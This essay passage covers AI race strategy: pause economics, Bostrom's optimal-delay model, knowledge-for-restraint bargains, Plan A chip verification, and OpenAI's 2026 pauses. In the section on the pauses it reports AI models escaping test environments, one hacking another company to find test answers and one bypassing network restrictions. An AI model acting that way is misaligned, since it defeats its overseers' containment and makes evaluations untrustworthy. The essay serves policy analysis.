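The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, enters the calculation again, this time as a reason to race. If the party's launch has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, the rival's has an 80 per cent chance and *C* is 10, the lower risk alone is worth 1, as much as the whole prize. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds that it is greatest for those who fear catastrophe most. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

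Aschenbrenner makes a related argument about countries. He argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage to work on safety at the critical moment, much as a leader does in the models where being ahead allows more caution.

This reasoning holds if the rival really will launch and is less careful. But every developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. If two developers each consider themselves ten percentage points safer than the other, at least one is wrong, and both will hurry. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious party decides for everyone. If five well-meaning developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking an unsafe system for a safe one, the chance that at least one launches it is 41 per cent.

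Entering the race can also make the rival less careful. Suppose a rival working alone has an 80 per cent chance of building a safe system, but only a 60 per cent chance if it has to hurry. A more careful competitor then enters, with an 85 per cent chance of building a safe system even in a race. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance of safety falls from 80 to 72.5 per cent. Entering improves safety only if the newcomer has more than an 80 per cent chance of winning. The argument for a careful leader is therefore stronger when that developer is already far ahead than when it would have to join a close race.

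Even a large lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it up on safety work. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat safety as an important goal and could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. They see little sign that the Trump administration, whose declared aim is "global AI dominance", cares whether superintelligence would share human goals.

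## What a leader can do with its lead

A leader can use its lead for purposes other than domination. It can slow down to make its technology safer, trade some of its knowledge for a rival's restraint, press for limits that bind everyone, or join forces with another developer.

### Slowing down while ahead

A leader can slow down without anyone's permission. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the United States might "cash in" parts of a healthy lead by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or by moving a large share of its computers to alignment research, the work of making AI do what its developers intend. He thinks a two-year lead could leave room for this, but a two-month lead would leave none.

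How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. If the follower keeps its pace and the leader works at a fraction *v* of that pace, a lead of *L* months runs out after *L*/(1 − *v*) months. A six-month lead lasts six months if the leader stops, a year if it works at half speed, and three years if it slows by a sixth. The lead could last longer if the follower relies on copying, because a slower leader produces less to copy.

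In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers this the most attractive kind of pause. It needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, since it ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is clear enough, that competitor might stop too. But Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up roughly the whole American lead over China, and no American company is that far ahead of its domestic competitors.

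Leaders may also fail to stop when they can. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb, yet the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it on grounds of conscience. The United States had other reasons to continue by that time, including the war against Japan. A leader in AI could likewise find new reasons to hurry after its original rival had fallen far behind.

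A leader can spend its lead on safety without depending on a rival's promises, but it has to know how far behind its rivals are, including in models they have not released. Everyone else has to trust the leader to spend the time on safety and not on its next product.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In July one of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company to look for the test answers. Kokotajlo discusses the incident in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

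In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and some other research had stopped until engineers could move it to more secure systems.

OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a developer with a fixed number of computers monitored everything this way, it would have about a sixth less computing power for other work. If its progress slowed in proportion, it would take three years to lose a six-month lead. A permanent precaution can therefore use up a lead much more slowly than a long halt, provided that it is enough to keep the technology under control.

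The second pause began on 20 September, after an AI agent bypassed the network restrictions in its training environment and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped. ChatGPT remained available to the public. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

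The company wrote of "great cost and delays" in August. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's later statement that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company gave no figure for the loss from either pause. Together the pauses lasted about three and a half weeks, which could be an American company's entire lead over its nearest competitor but is only about a seventh of a six-month lead over Chinese developers. The time actually lost may have been shorter, because other work continued, or longer, because the biggest run waited longer.

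OpenAI could not count on its competitors to stop with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both companies were preparing to go public, which made delays especially awkward. Anthropic later paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, but 北京商报 links this to escapes by Anthropic's own models.

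These events show that a leading developer will stop for a few weeks after a visible failure, but they are weak evidence that one would stop for six months because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

### How long a delay is worth

Bostrom's paper includes a model of how long a developer should wait before launching superintelligence. In the model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch brings medicine that raises this to 1,400 years, and a failed launch kills everyone. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, but people keep dying of ordinary causes during the wait.

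Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. A little more waiting lowers the risk of failure, *p*, at a rate of *rp*. It also costs some people their chance of a much longer life. The gain and the cost balance when

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The developer should wait until the risk has fallen to this level, however high it was at the start. If research halves the risk each year, *r* is 0.69 and the level is 3.4 per cent. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the level is 19 per cent, because waiting longer would reduce the risk too slowly to justify the delay. The table gives the best delay according to Bostrom's formula.

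| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of these delays are longer than any developer's present lead. Suppose the initial risk is 20 per cent and research halves it each year. A leader that uses a six-month lead for this research reduces the risk to 14 per cent, but would need another two years to reach 3.4 per cent. It could take those two years without being overtaken only if its rivals also waited.

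Short pauses are more useful in a more elaborate version of the model. Bostrom expects safety research to advance very fast for the first weeks or months after artificial general intelligence exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. Progress would stay fairly fast for about another year and then slow. If research reduced the risk at a rate of 90 per cent a year, a six-month pause would cut a 20 per cent risk to about 6 per cent. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the technology and being ready to pause just before full deployment.

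That advice implies that a leader should save its lead for the end. But that is also when it has the most to gain by carrying on, especially if it believes a short lead could be decisive.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive now, and Bostrom wrote in a discussion of the paper on LessWrong that he would not argue that this is the correct ethical stance. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction. The results also depend on the prospect of a very long life. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the best delay in the example above would rise from 2.6 to 4.1 years. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify waiting for decades if it came before superintelligence.

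### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader can also offer knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, who also co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, models a race between two states. In each period a state can pay to do research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, in which case the state that made it wins and the race ends.

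Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader is certain to win as long as the deal holds. The follower gives up its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without doing the research itself. Both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

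A larger gap makes the follower more willing to accept the deal and the leader less willing. In one of the paper's examples, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. A follower that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it might well win. A follower that is three or more behind would accept the deal, but the leader would rather race because it will probably win without giving anything away. The deal holds only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind.

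This middle range exists when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough for even a distant follower to keep researching. If they are worth less, a follower that is far enough behind drops out or accepts the deal, so a larger gap is safer. If they are worth much more, no deal is possible, whatever the gap.

Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's loss in the example from 4 to 1, the follower would accept the deal at any distance, but the leader no longer feared the race enough to share anything.

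Paying the follower to stop research sometimes works, but it can fail where sharing knowledge would succeed. A follower that stops research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay. A follower that foresees this will refuse the money from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a reason to keep it.

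Stafford and Trager also found that the bargain can survive without perfect inspection. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret, and only an accident would reveal it to the leader. The bargain still holds if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are damaging enough. In another version, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over knowledge on a fixed schedule. If an honest leader has the bad luck to find nothing new, it may run out of knowledge to share and appear to be cheating, which can end the bargain.

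One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The evidence is mixed. Some studies find that civilian help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

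Aschenbrenner cites the same treaty but attributes it to American strength, while Stafford and Trager emphasise how close behind some of the followers were. The United States and the Soviet Union added the promises to share civilian technology only after other countries objected to their draft, and several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade.

A similar bargain over AI would be harder to design. Nuclear inspectors can often distinguish a power station from a weapons programme, but the same AI research may help a country run its hospitals and build a more dangerous system. The follower must also accept that the leader will win, and a government that expects the winner to dominate it would sign only if it were nearly certain of losing. Nobody can convert a six-month lag into a number of discoveries, so nobody knows whether the gap between the United States and China is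 the right size for such a bargain.

### Limits that bind everyone

A leader that wants more time than its lead allows can ask its rivals to slow down with it. The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

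Plan A would ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research and make AI research public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let each country work on safety without fearing that the other was "cutting corners and racing ahead". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

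Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the United States and China would check on each other. Each would bring almost all the AI chips on its territory under control, then move them to licensed data centres. The other country's auditors would install monitoring equipment there and make sure nobody tampered with it. More auditors in the chip factories would follow new chips to the licensed sites. The aim is for the United States to be confident that it can account for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips.

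The remaining 1.5 per cent could still matter. Moonshot overtook an older American model with little more than a hundredth of the computing power, and open research would give a secret project the latest methods. Plan A tries to limit this danger by making most progress come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see, rather than from better algorithms, which spread easily. The plan would fail if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI.

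The leader gives up more through this kind of openness than the follower does. If American research is ahead, publishing it gives away much of what keeps it ahead. Publishing makes sense for a government that fears losing control of AI, as in the models where two countries prefer to pause together, but not for one that expects to win safely. The monitoring technology would also take one or two years to develop, which is longer than the present American lead. A leader that waited for the technology before negotiating might have little left to offer.

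Plan A asks both countries to open up, which avoids part of the dispute that helped sink the Baruch Plan, over who should move first. Aschenbrenner, however, considers a treaty on AI safety "fanciful". He argues that governments worried enough about superintelligence to sign one would also understand how much they could gain by breaking it. If one country could race through an intelligence explosion in a few months, the other might discover the breach too late. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating, and the other country has to respond, before the cheater gains an irreversible advantage.

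Bostrom warns that an agreement could drive work into secret programmes or cause a conflict when one country accuses another of cheating. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. Strict enforcement would reduce some of these dangers but could result in a permanent ban or an oppressive system of control. He suggests that two equally advanced countries could instead suspend large training runs for a short, fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle. This would require less trust than Plan A, because checking that a data centre is idle is easier than working out what it is computing.

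Two less specific proposals appeared on 30 November 2026. In one, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain can bring countries together, but it can offer little restraint of its own because the leading developers are American and Chinese. Even Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, belongs to an American company.

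The other proposal came from OpenAI, a leading developer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin reports that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The company argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, but it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

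### Joining a safer project

Developers could also reduce the pressure to race by working together near the end. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

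The promise could give a leader more time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger known lead allows more safety. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.95 and 0.7, and enmity is 1. The first team can maintain a safety level of only 0.05. If the second team joins it, its nearest rival is the third, and it can maintain a level of 0.3 without becoming more capable.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. The company did not mention it when explaining its August 2026 pause. The nearest commitment in its recent statements is that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI asks every leading developer to match that commitment, but it does not oblige anyone to help a competitor. In the same post, OpenAI praises competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power, and a merger of leading developers would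 reduce that competition.

The charter's wording also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to success. Rivals hide their best models, and each developer tends to think itself the most careful, so OpenAI could sincerely conclude that no rival qualified. An outside body could make that judgement, but it would need access to both companies' unreleased work. A developer that joined its rival would have to trust the rival with the finished system, having given up the means to build its own. Shareholders might object to abandoning a product worth billions, and competition authorities might block a merger or treat an agreement to stop competing as illegal. Such a deal would therefore need clear terms and legal approval well before anyone knew who would win if it were to be useful near the end of a race.
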